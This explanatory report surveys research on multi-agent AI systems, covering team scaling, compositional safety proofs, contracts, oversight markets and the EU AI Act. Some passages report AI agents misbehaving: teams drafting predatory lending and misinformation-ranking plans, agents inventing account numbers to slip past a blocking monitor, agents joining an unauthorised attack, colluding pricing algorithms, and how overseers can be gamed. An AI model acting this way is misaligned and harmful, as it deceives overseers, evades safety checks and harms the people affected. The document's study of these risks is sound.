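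The second number is uncertain too. If the 260 results were independent, a value so far from zero would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004). But they come from only six tests, and results from the same test tend to resemble each other. After a correction for this, the evidence is weak (p = 0.105). The paper still calls the threshold its most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor in its own right. That shows only that configurations tend to score higher on tasks that one agent already does well, not that there is a threshold.

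In 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tests, the rule correctly indicated whether any team would beat the single agent. On software repair, GPT-5-nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in its best team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% alone to 55% in its best team. But each score comes from only 20 tasks. A model that scores low by luck will probably improve on a second test, and one that scores high by luck will probably get worse. Part of this pattern would therefore appear even if teams made no difference.

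Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested other team designs on tasks from the same command-line benchmark and got a different result. They compared one agent with teams of three, five and seven. The agents worked mostly in sequence, with roles such as exploring, solving and testing, and passed on short summaries. GPT-5-mini's results improved from one agent to three and again from three to five, while costs grew roughly in proportion to team size. They concluded that a model must exceed a minimum ability before more agents help. A forecast may therefore need a lower limit on model ability as well as an upper one, and both limits may depend on the team's design.

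Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, were more optimistic. Their framework supported collaboration among more than a thousand agents, and they describe quality as following a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. This curve is hard to forecast from because its early part looks much the same whether the final score will be modest or high.

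### What the error figures mean

The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed on average, so the 17.2 figure cannot be a ratio of failure rates.

The larger figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that agents produced while working. They are consistent with an orchestrator catching some mistakes before they spread. But in the fitted equation, error amplification by itself had no clear effect on scores (p = 0.658).

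The equation also uses one value for each architecture's error amplification across all models and tests. The same is true of its other coordination measurements, such as messages per turn, so they can't show whether one centralised team worked more smoothly than another. These measurements also come from running the teams, so a developer would have to build a new architecture before the equation could predict its score.

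### How good are the predictions?

The researchers tested the equation by cross-validation. They divided the configurations into five parts, fitted the equation to four of them and predicted the scores in the fifth, then repeated this for each part. The result was an R² of 0.373, where R² compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared errors from guessing the average)

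R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. An R² of 0.373 means that the equation's squared error is about 37% lower than that of guessing the average. Its typical error is only about 21% lower, because √(1 − 0.373) is about 0.79.

Most of this accuracy comes from four terms based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. An equation with just these terms has an R² of 0.360. Adding sixteen more, including all the coordination measurements, raises it by only 0.013. A standard criterion that penalises extra terms ranks the 20-term equation last among the four versions in the paper.

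The equation did much better at choosing an architecture. It identified the best of the five in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a method that used only the models' abilities. The two results are compatible because an equation can misestimate how hard a task is and still correctly predict that a centralised team suits it.

But the held-out configurations came from the same six tests as the rest. When the equation predicted a result for GPT-5 on the financial test, it had usually already been fitted to results for other models and architectures on that test. A harder check is to fit the equation without one of the tests, then predict all the scores on that test. The paper reports that predicting scores on an unfamiliar kind of task was difficult, but gives no figure.

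The researchers also tried the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using the web research test. It predicted that a hybrid team would do best for all three, with a score of 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did better each time, with 48% to 50%. The equation predicted the same results for all three models because they had the same score on the index of general ability, but GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34%. The 87% success rate is therefore good evidence that the equation can help choose among familiar designs on familiar tasks, but only weak evidence that it works for anything newer.

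An earlier edition of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covered 180 configurations on four tests and found that teams with a lot of coordination did clearly worse when a task involved many tools. The later edition added two tests, and across all six the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

All 260 configurations used copies of a single model, so they are a poor guide to networks of different components. In a separate trial with 13 mixed teams, centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made only of their stronger model, while decentralised teams scored 2.0 points higher. A team with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as orchestrator and the stronger Sonnet 4.5 as workers scored 42%, and swapping their roles lowered the score to 37%. A forecaster therefore needs to know each member's role as well as which models are in the network.

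### Simulating a swarm

Another approach is to simulate the task instead of running real agents on it. Chai (2026) argues in *Predictable Swarm Scaling* that, under suitable conditions, a simulation can roughly estimate the best structure for a swarm and how the swarm's results will grow with its size.

Chai represents a task as a graph of steps, some of which can start only after others are finished. The modeled task is a search for a better recipe, such as one for training a language model. A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each new step is a variant of a step in the layer above, and steps that brought larger improvements get more variants. Some steps also combine several earlier ones.

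The simulation assigns every step a value and a required time. Near the start, about five variants in six improve on the step they came from, but in the deepest layer only about one in three does. The time needed for a step rises from 1 unit to 10. Chai can then run one agent or a swarm on the same graph and record either the share of steps finished or the best value found.

These settings imply a rough limit on how much a larger swarm can help. One agent would take about 3,000 units of time to complete all 723 steps. But a step in the deepest layer depends on a chain of steps through all 17 layers, which takes 93.5 units to complete. Even unlimited agents could therefore finish the whole graph only about 30 times as fast as one agent.

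Making several independent attempts also helps, because some directions are more promising than others. In the simulation, each attempt explores its own graph, and about one graph in six contains a recipe worth at least 0.95 on Chai's scale, where 1 is an excellent result. If agents could explore every graph fully, the chance of finding such a recipe would be 52% with four attempts (1 − (5/6)⁴) and 84% with ten. But copies of the same model might keep choosing similar directions, which would reduce the benefit.

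Chai fitted the shape of the simulated graphs to records of two real searches, one for a recipe to train a language model and one for a recipe to train an image generator. The simulated graphs resemble the real ones in how often steps combine earlier work and how unevenly variants spread. In the language-model search, the best recipe was 94% of the way down both the real and simulated graphs. In the image-generator search, it was 92% of the way down the real graph and 88% of the way down the simulated one. But Chai chose some of the simulation's settings by hand, and two searches for training recipes are little evidence about writing software or proving a theorem.

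The simulation also assumes that agents finish every step they start, though some steps take longer than others. The method can therefore predict how fast a swarm will complete a task whose steps are already known. It can't show whether ten agents together could manage a step that none could manage alone, because the simulated task contains no such step.

### Can statistics reveal a real team?

Information theory can be used to detect whether agents are working as a group. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests this with the earlier game in which ten agents' numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. If all ten raise their numbers when the total is too low, they overshoot, and if all ten then lower them, they undershoot. They do better when some change their numbers a lot and others barely change theirs.

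One of the paper's measures asks whether the state of the whole group predicts its future better than the separate agents do. If V is the group's error and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses, the measure is

I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)],

where I, as before, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A positive result indicates synergy.

In a smaller example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, but their choices either match in every round or differ in every round. The previous round therefore completely predicts whether they differ, which is worth 1 bit of information. One agent's choice alone predicts nothing about it, so the measure is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If both agents instead always make the same choice and never change it, the group's choice is again completely predictable, but either agent's previous choice alone is enough to predict it,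 so the measure is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Duplicated information lowers the measure, so a group can have some synergy and still get a negative score.

With only a few rounds of data, chance patterns can look like synergy, so the paper compares the real guesses with scrambled versions. One version mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves its own guessing pattern but breaks any coordination with the others. Synergy should be higher in the real data than in the scrambled data.

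The main experiment used GPT-4.1, with 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents got only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a job, a personality and values. In the third, agents had personas and were also told to think about what other agents might do.

Synergy appeared in all three conditions, but only when the data were pooled. Individually, 3.5% of groups passed the usual 5% significance test, no more than chance would produce, so the test can't reliably identify a particular group as a team. Agents with personas developed more stable differences from one another, and those told to think about others developed still more. In this last condition alone, the guesses of three agents together gave clear information about the group's next error, a sign that their behaviour had become coordinated.

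None of this made a significant difference to how often the groups found the target. Groups with more synergy were more successful only if they also had more redundancy, meaning information that several agents share. The paper suggests that agents need to work towards the same goal while doing different things.

Ability also depends on the model in ways the measure does not capture. Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to escape the cycle of overshooting and undershooting. Agents based on Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do.

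The choice of measure also affects the result. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to look. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate shared information from synergy, and some of the requirements behind them contradict one another. A claim of synergy is more convincing if it holds under several reasonable choices, as the main result for the guessing game did.

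The larger limitation for forecasting is that these measures need a record of the network in operation. They could show that a pilot network has begun to coordinate, but they can't be calculated from its members' separate test scores.

Those scores may not measure how well an agent works with others. Riedl and Rosas describe a study by Riedl and Weidmann that measured how well people answered questions alone and with an AI model. Skill at working with the AI was statistically distinct from skill at working alone, and the AI helped people even on questions that it could not answer by itself. People who were better at understanding what others think did better with the AI but not alone. Developers could test agents similarly by pairing each one with a standard partner before adding it to a network. But the people in the study all worked with one AI partner, so it is unclear how well such a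 test would predict an agent's work with different partners.

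## Does testing each component show that the whole is safe?

Testing every component before connecting it can catch one that is dangerous by itself, but it can miss dangers that arise only when components work together. Both a short proof and experiments with teams of agents show this.

### What can two components reach together?

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system as a set of abilities and a set of rules. Each rule specifies which abilities together yield others. The closure of a starting set of abilities is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until they add nothing new.

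A program computes the closure by counting how many inputs each rule still lacks. Whenever an ability becomes available, the program lowers the count of every rule that needs it. When a rule's count reaches zero, its outputs become available. The program stops when no rule adds anything new.

One of his examples is a system that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two abilities, reading the customer's request and looking up the customer's profile:

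| Round | Rules that apply | New abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request allows three searches | Search flights, search hotels, check visa rules |
| 2 | The profile and the flight and hotel searches together allow a price comparison | Find the best prices |
| 3 | Prices and the visa check together allow a flight booking; prices alone allow a hotel booking | Book a flight, book a hotel |
| 4 | Both bookings together allow an itinerary; the flight allows insurance; the hotel allows local tips | Issue an itinerary, sell insurance, suggest activities |
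| 5 | Flight, hotel and insurance together allow a package | Offer a discounted package |

The rule for comparing prices starts with a count of three. The profile lowers the count to two at the start, and the two searches lower it to zero after round 1 makes them available. After round 5, the system has all 12 abilities.

Now suppose the two starting abilities belong to different agents. The agent that reads requests can also reach the three searches, which gives it four abilities, but it can't compare prices without a profile. The agent that looks up profiles can't reach anything else. Working separately, the agents cover five abilities in total, but together they reach all 12. If company policy forbids any AI system from booking flights, each agent passes a test for that ability, but the pair fails.

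The general proof needs only three abilities. Let f be a forbidden ability, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Writing cl for the closure:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which does not contain f.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which does not contain f.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which does.

Two sets can therefore be safe separately and unsafe together, but only if some rule has at least two inputs. If every rule had only one, each reachable ability would trace back to a single starting ability. One of the two agents would have that starting ability, so it could reach the forbidden ability alone, and a test of that agent could find it.

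### What the proof means for an auditor

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have known the same effect for decades, and security specialists have long studied how permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. He presents his contribution as applying the idea to AI agents. He works for an AI company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so he has a commercial interest in them.

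The proof is correct, but it shows only that separate tests cannot guarantee safety in general. How often joint rules occur has to be measured. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). An automatic rule identified many of the dependencies, and people checked a tenth of the records. He had not yet finished a planned replication on two more benchmarks. Most of these dependencies are presumably as harmless as needing both a price and a visa check to book a flight. The result suggests that joint rules are common, but it does not measure how many lead to danger.

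An auditor who knows all the rules can check a particular network in time proportional to the rules' total size, so an ordinary computer could handle a million short rules quickly. Spera also proves that detecting joint abilities is P-complete, which means that extra processors probably can't speed it up much in the worst case, since each round may depend on the one before, but this matters little when one processor is enough.

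Listing every dangerous combination in advance can be far harder. Suppose a forbidden ability needs 20 inputs, and either of two components can supply each one. The network has only 40 components, but there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to choose one supplier for each input. Each choice is a minimal dangerous combination, meaning that removing any one component makes it safe. With 100 such inputs, no computer could list them all. Checking each proposed network is more practical.

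Two of the paper's other claims appear to be wrong, although neither affects the main proof. Spera states that deciding whether a given combination is minimal is "coNP-complete", which would mean there is almost certainly no fast method. But an auditor can check this by computing the closure once for the whole combination and once with each component left out, which takes 11 runs for ten components.

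He also claims that new abilities bring diminishing returns, which would let a developer choose additions one at a time and still do nearly as well as possible. His own three-ability example contradicts this. Adding u₂ to a system with no abilities gains only u₂, but adding it to a system that already has u₁ also gains f. A one-at-a-time search can therefore miss a pair of abilities that matters only in combination.

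The main practical difficulty is knowing the rules. The calculation can reveal overlooked consequences of known rules, but it can't supply a missing rule, and if nobody foresaw an ability, the rule that produces it is probably missing. Spera leaves open how to learn the rules from records of tool use, and how to handle rules that work only some of the time, as most rules about language models would.

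His model also cannot represent a component that restrains the others. In the model, a safe system stays safe whatever is removed from it, but a real system could become unsafe if it lost the program that asks a person to approve each payment.

### When a team behaves worse than one agent

A safety test also has to consider what a system will choose to do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone. Its own experiments mostly involve ordinary users and test whether a team behaves as well as a single agent based on the same model.

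The researchers, mainly from Anthropic and the MATS research programme, built 12 simulated tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics. In ten of them, a consulting firm writes a proposal for a client. The firm's managers, specialists and interns are AI agents that email one another. Each of these cases resembles conduct for which a US federal agency took action against a company or person. In the other two tasks, a software team builds either a news recommendation system or a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

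AI graders scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, meaning how well they followed principles adapted from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and counted results such as how often they recommended misinformation or missed sepsis cases. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on average than a single agent on the business goal and lower on ethics.

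In one task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers often come from lower-income households and certain minority communities, and they frequently refinance, extend their loans or pay late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and suggested fairer loans and financial education instead. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and encouraging borrowers to refinance. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. Some of the team's agents had raised ethical concerns, but these led to a plan for documents to help the bank defend itself against regulators.

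Single agents refused more often, and a refusal receives the highest ethics score, but refusals explain only about 22% of the gap in the consulting tasks. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher on the seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also found the teams' work less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams averaged 0.38 and single agents averaged 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was chosen for expertise in ethics.

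Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to division of labour. An agent that only searched the web or projected revenue tended not to ask whether the whole plan was fair, while an agent working alone could see all of it. When agents did object, others sometimes ignored their emails and left them out of later ones. Agents also tended to accommodate each other by adding warnings to an unethical idea instead of rejecting it. According to Infobae, agents also joined the Hugging Face attack out of a wish to be helpful.

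In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation higher. Of the 50 articles the team's program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. This is a handoff loss in which the lost information is a constraint on the whole task. Testing each agent in its narrow role might not reveal the problem, because a task such as projecting revenue looks harmless by itself. This explanation is plausible, but it is based mainly on reading transcripts.

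The researchers repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far teams were ahead of single agents on business and behind them on ethics, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Business lead, Opus 4.1 | Business lead, Opus 4.5 | Ethics deficit, Opus 4.1 | Ethics deficit, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.550 | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.045 |
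| Sepsis treatment | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the two settings where the teams' ethics deficit almost disappeared, their business lead did too. The tasks make it hard to do well on both goals, so the teams' commercial success may explain part of the deficit. On the news task, Opus 4.5 was more cautious both alone and in a team, which left the gap between single agents and teams unchanged. Even so, its teams scored about 0.07 higher on ethics than single agents based on Opus 4.1. A safer model can therefore make a team safer without making it as safe as the model alone.

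The result also varies between developers. Shen and colleagues found a large gap with Claude Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails or format them correctly. Within the consulting firm, how the agents were connected made little difference across 90 variations with 3 to 16 agents.

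Writing the lending plan did not take a new ability, since a single agent presumably could have written it but refused. So even a perfect list of what each component can do would not have predicted the team's behaviour.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between agents into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. *The AI risk repository* (2024) uses the same types.

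Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on the US rule that drivers move right to make way for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian rule that they move left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers deliberately paired incompatible models, but each could have passed a test on its own country's rule.

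Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which language models shared resources such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Making each agent more faithful to its owner does not prevent such outcomes if the owners' interests conflict.

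Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, often at the expense of someone else. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, and studies found that profit margins rose by 28% where two competing stations had both adopted them. Algorithms can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude. A test of one algorithm against a fixed competitor could miss this, because the behaviour depends on how the competitor responds. The unauthorised cooperation in the Hugging Face incident also counts as collusion.

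Hammond and colleagues list seven conditions that can lead to these failures:

- Agents have private information.
- Small changes or errors spread through the network.
- Training or competition favours harmful behaviour.
- Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops.
- Agents can't make promises that others trust.
- New goals or abilities arise from the combination.
- Connections give attackers new openings.

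Only the sixth is about emergence in the sense of a new ability or goal. A network can therefore be dangerous without being more capable than its parts. In 2025 the researchers warned that developers were still testing AI systems in isolation. The experiments by Shen and colleagues are one attempt to test systems together, but they cover teams with a common goal, which leaves out most cases of conflict.

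### How contracts can make a whole system safe

Engineers have long built reliable systems from separate parts, and Spera's proof does not rule this out. The proof concerns tests of parts in isolation, whereas engineers also specify how the parts may interact. In an assume-guarantee contract, for example, a component guarantees certain behaviour as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions.

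*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid information about what the company has authorised. The agent guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorised limit.

Contracts can support a conclusion about the whole system if each component's assumptions match what the others guarantee. Suppose the contracts guarantee that the policy service returns the correct limit, the agent never requests more than that limit, and a payment program pays exactly what the agent requests. Then no single refund exceeds the limit, and an engineer can establish this without testing every possible customer conversation.

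But if the limit is $100 and two such agents handle the same order, each can request $100 without breaking its contract, and the customer receives $200. To limit the total, the engineer could make the payment program reject any request that would bring payments for an order above $100. This check works at the interface, whatever the agents intend. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how engineers can combine the guarantees of several modules and reuse the result in a larger system. They still have to check that each new combination is compatible, but they don't have to repeat every proof about the parts.

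Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires each agent to meet its own obligation while assuming that all the others meet theirs. This can work for rules of the form "this must never happen". Before the first violation, every agent would have met its obligation, so it is enough to prove that no agent can be the first to break one. When agents act at the same moment, each must rely only on what the others have already done. The method uses a "shield" to limit the actions each agent can choose from, so the guarantee does not depend on the agent's judgement.

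Ordinary software suits this approach well because its code determines what it can do. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system that divides large programs into functions with contracts. Language-model agents suggest what to check, and a conventional checking program determines, within set bounds, whether each check succeeds, so nobody has to trust the language models' judgement about the result. The system found real bugs in heavily tested code, including drivers too complex to check in one piece.

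### What language-model agents lack

A contract needs a precise guarantee. It is easy to write a formula for a refund limit, but hard to write one that rules out predatory lending. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour. On one benchmark, when language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. An agent can satisfy a faulty formula and still do what the company wanted to prevent.

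Many checks also require a complete plan before the system starts. One tool in the review can check workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but someone has to specify the workflow first. An agent that chooses each step after reading the result of the last one has no complete plan to check. Dantas and colleagues think verifying the critical parts of plans made this way and combining the guarantees is promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated this at scale. They list multi-agent verification among the field's open problems.

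The usual alternative is to check each action or message as it happens. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a program that does this for messages between agents. The program gives weaker guarantees so that its checks are fast enough for live use. Such a program can verify that a message has the right format and that a price is within a permitted range, but it can't generally tell whether a summary has left out an ethical objection.

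Blocking unsafe actions may not lead to good results. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling customers' transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, they invented account numbers and other identifiers to get around it. The other tasks include some that the agents never finished, so they did not necessarily all end in harm. The review rates this evidence as very uncertain because it comes from one study of two open models in a narrow setting.

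We can rarely guarantee that a language model will never do something, so a contract might instead limit how often it does. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for such contracts. Suppose a system has ten components, and each has at most a 0.1% chance per run of breaking its guarantee while its assumptions hold. The chance that at least one does so in a given run is then at most 1% (10 × 0.1%), even if their errors are correlated. With 1,000 components, the same calculation gives a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing.

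The 0.1% also has to apply to the inputs that a component receives inside the network. Developers who test the component alone may get a figure that is much too low. In the lending example, the model refused when one agent had the bank's whole request, but helped with the plan when several agents shared the work.

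## How could a network be overseen when nobody built it as a whole?

Contracts between components work only if someone can set the terms for all of them. When the components belong to different companies, that power has to come from an agreement, a shared platform or the law. Legal duties fall on people and companies, so a regulator first has to find someone who is responsible for the whole network.

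### What the rules attach to

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. It becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission says that agents have no legal category of their own, but that an agent usually counts as a system with a general-purpose model inside it.

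Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, set out what providers of general-purpose models must do. Every provider has to document its model and give information to companies that build on it, with an exception for some openly licensed models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

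The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). The total covers only the training of that one model, so running 10,000 copies of it or connecting it to another company's model adds nothing. The threshold is practical because a developer can calculate training computation before release but can't know what other people will later connect to the model.

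The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* begins with the model's parameter count, training data and training computation. The Commission adds that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. It could therefore designate a model that had become important to a network, but these powers don't seem to let it designate the network itself.

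The EU AI Act's main duties for AI systems depend on their purpose. A system is high-risk if it is meant for a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Its provider must manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

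California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also applies to single models. Its threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶ training operations, and the developer's later fine-tuning counts toward it. Neither law adds together the computation used to train models that work together.

### Three models and a fourth company

Suppose three companies each train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and a fourth connects the models through an orchestrator. Each model is below the EU threshold, but their combined training compute of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations is above it. That total would be a poor measure of the network's ability, since three models that know the same things may do little better together than one of them alone.

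Who has to test the combination depends on what it is for. The table assumes that the models are not openly licensed and that the Commission has not designated any of them:

| Situation | Duties of the three model companies | Who must test the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The system ranks job applicants | Document the models; agree in writing to provide information and access | The fourth company |
| The system is for any task, with no uses clearly excluded | The same | Probably the fourth company |
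| The system finds security flaws in software, with high-risk uses clearly excluded | Document the models | Nobody |
| There is no fourth company, and the agents find one another | Document the models | Nobody |

In the recruitment case, the fourth company is the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires it to make written agreements with its suppliers, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The suppliers don't have to test their models together. Suppliers of free, openly licensed tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If the system's memory store were an exempt tool, its makers wouldn't have to agree to give the fourth company this information or access.

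The fourth company could not avoid high-risk classification by dividing the work among several systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that draft guidelines from May 2026 treat linked systems, including agents, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also cover the case in the second row. They count high-risk uses as intended if a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

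The third row shows the largest gap for a system that somebody did build. The provider of a single model trained above the threshold would have to test it adversarially. The fourth company has no such duty, even if its combination of models is just as good at finding security flaws. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that a company that changes a model can become the provider of the modified model. Passing messages between unchanged models would not seem to count as changing them.

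Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer. That would suit this case, because the fourth company designs the orchestrator and can run the whole system before release. Another proposal would classify very autonomous systems as high-risk whatever their purpose. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, supports considering this, but would also take into account how far an agent acts on its own initiative and how sensitive its tools are. For example, a tool that can move money is much more sensitive than one that can only query a search engine.

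Neither proposal solves the case in the last row. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as someone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. If three companies' agents find one another through a shared protocol, each company is the provider of its own agent, but nobody is the provider of the combination. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues more broadly that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles allow for.

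The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse such interactions after release. But these duties cover only high-risk systems, and the duty concerning misuse extends only to what a provider could reasonably foresee. An ability that surprised everyone who knew the components would be hard to fit under that duty.

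A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose. If the fourth company replaces one of its three models, it can assess the system again. This is harder for a network that chooses partners from a public directory, because its members may change every hour and its agents may also change as they store memories. Nugteren says providers need guidance on when such continuous change requires reassessment.

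### What evaluators test now

Model providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to Nugteren, the code already lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies providers should evaluate, and tool use and interaction with other AI systems among the relevant capabilities. It also calls for techniques that make "ecosystems" of agents safer. The code therefore covers more than models that only answer questions, but testing one model's tendency to collude can't reveal behaviour that arises only with particular partners.

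Evaluators often test models with scaffolds and tools, as METR does when it measures time horizons, but they test groups less often. OpenAI meant to measure the agents in its July 2026 hacking test separately, so the network that formed was a failure of the test. The simulated consulting firm was a deliberate study of teams, but it used copies of one model. None of these tests covers the three-company case, in which each developer would need access to the others' models to test the whole network.

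No provider could test its agent with every possible partner, so Nugteren suggests testing how an agent behaves under competitive pressure, when it gets conflicting instructions, and when it must work with systems that have other goals. Several providers could also test their agents together in a shared environment. Model providers would state where they had not done such testing, and the companies that see the agents in use would be mainly responsible for testing them there. This division of labour is sensible where someone controls the setting, but tests with a standard set of partners could still miss a combination that causes problems.

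### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose overseeing the interactions between agents. They want agents to trade services inside controlled markets, and they propose four layers of defence because they expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes.

The market's rules are the first layer. The operator would let agents reach the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure only through approved gateways. Every agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, and so would any agent it created. Its registered role, such as data analyst, would determine which programs and data it could use. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if transactions suddenly multiplied or one group took an unusually large share of the computing power.

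These rules are meant to catch chain reactions and the accumulation of power, which can happen even when no agent is faulty. Nugteren cites the US "flash crash" of 2010, in which one sell order set off reactions among trading programs that temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual program had malfunctioned.

The operator would also use prices. An agent that filled a shared database with text 95% redundant with existing entries would pay a high fee for making the database slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before a risky task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found misconduct. The less often the overseer detects misconduct, the larger the bond has to be. If misconduct brings $10,000 and the overseer catches one case in five, the expected loss exceeds the gain only if the bond is more than $50,000,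 which honest small companies might not be able to afford.

The second layer is the safety of each agent. Developers would make agents resist manipulative messages from other agents and stop when an authorised person tells them to. Certifiers would check this before an agent entered the market and periodically afterwards. Stopping one agent may not be enough, because it may already have passed work to others. The market would therefore have to track every delegated task. This layer catches faulty or hijacked agents, but certifying each agent separately can't guarantee that a combination of them is safe.

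The third layer is monitoring. Independent, trained overseers would run it, using software to follow exchanges too fast for people to track. They would look for collusion, such as payments that travel in a circle, and for sudden improvements in what groups of agents can do. Testers would attack whole groups as well as single agents, and forensic tools would reconstruct what led to an incident. Some alarm thresholds would be secret and variable, since agents could learn to stay just below a fixed limit.

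The last layer consists of institutions outside the market. Courts would assign liability, and insurers would charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Governments would limit how much computing power one group could accumulate and agree on common standards, so that dangerous networks could not just move abroad. This layer deals with harm that the other layers failed to prevent, and gives owners a reason to prevent such harm.

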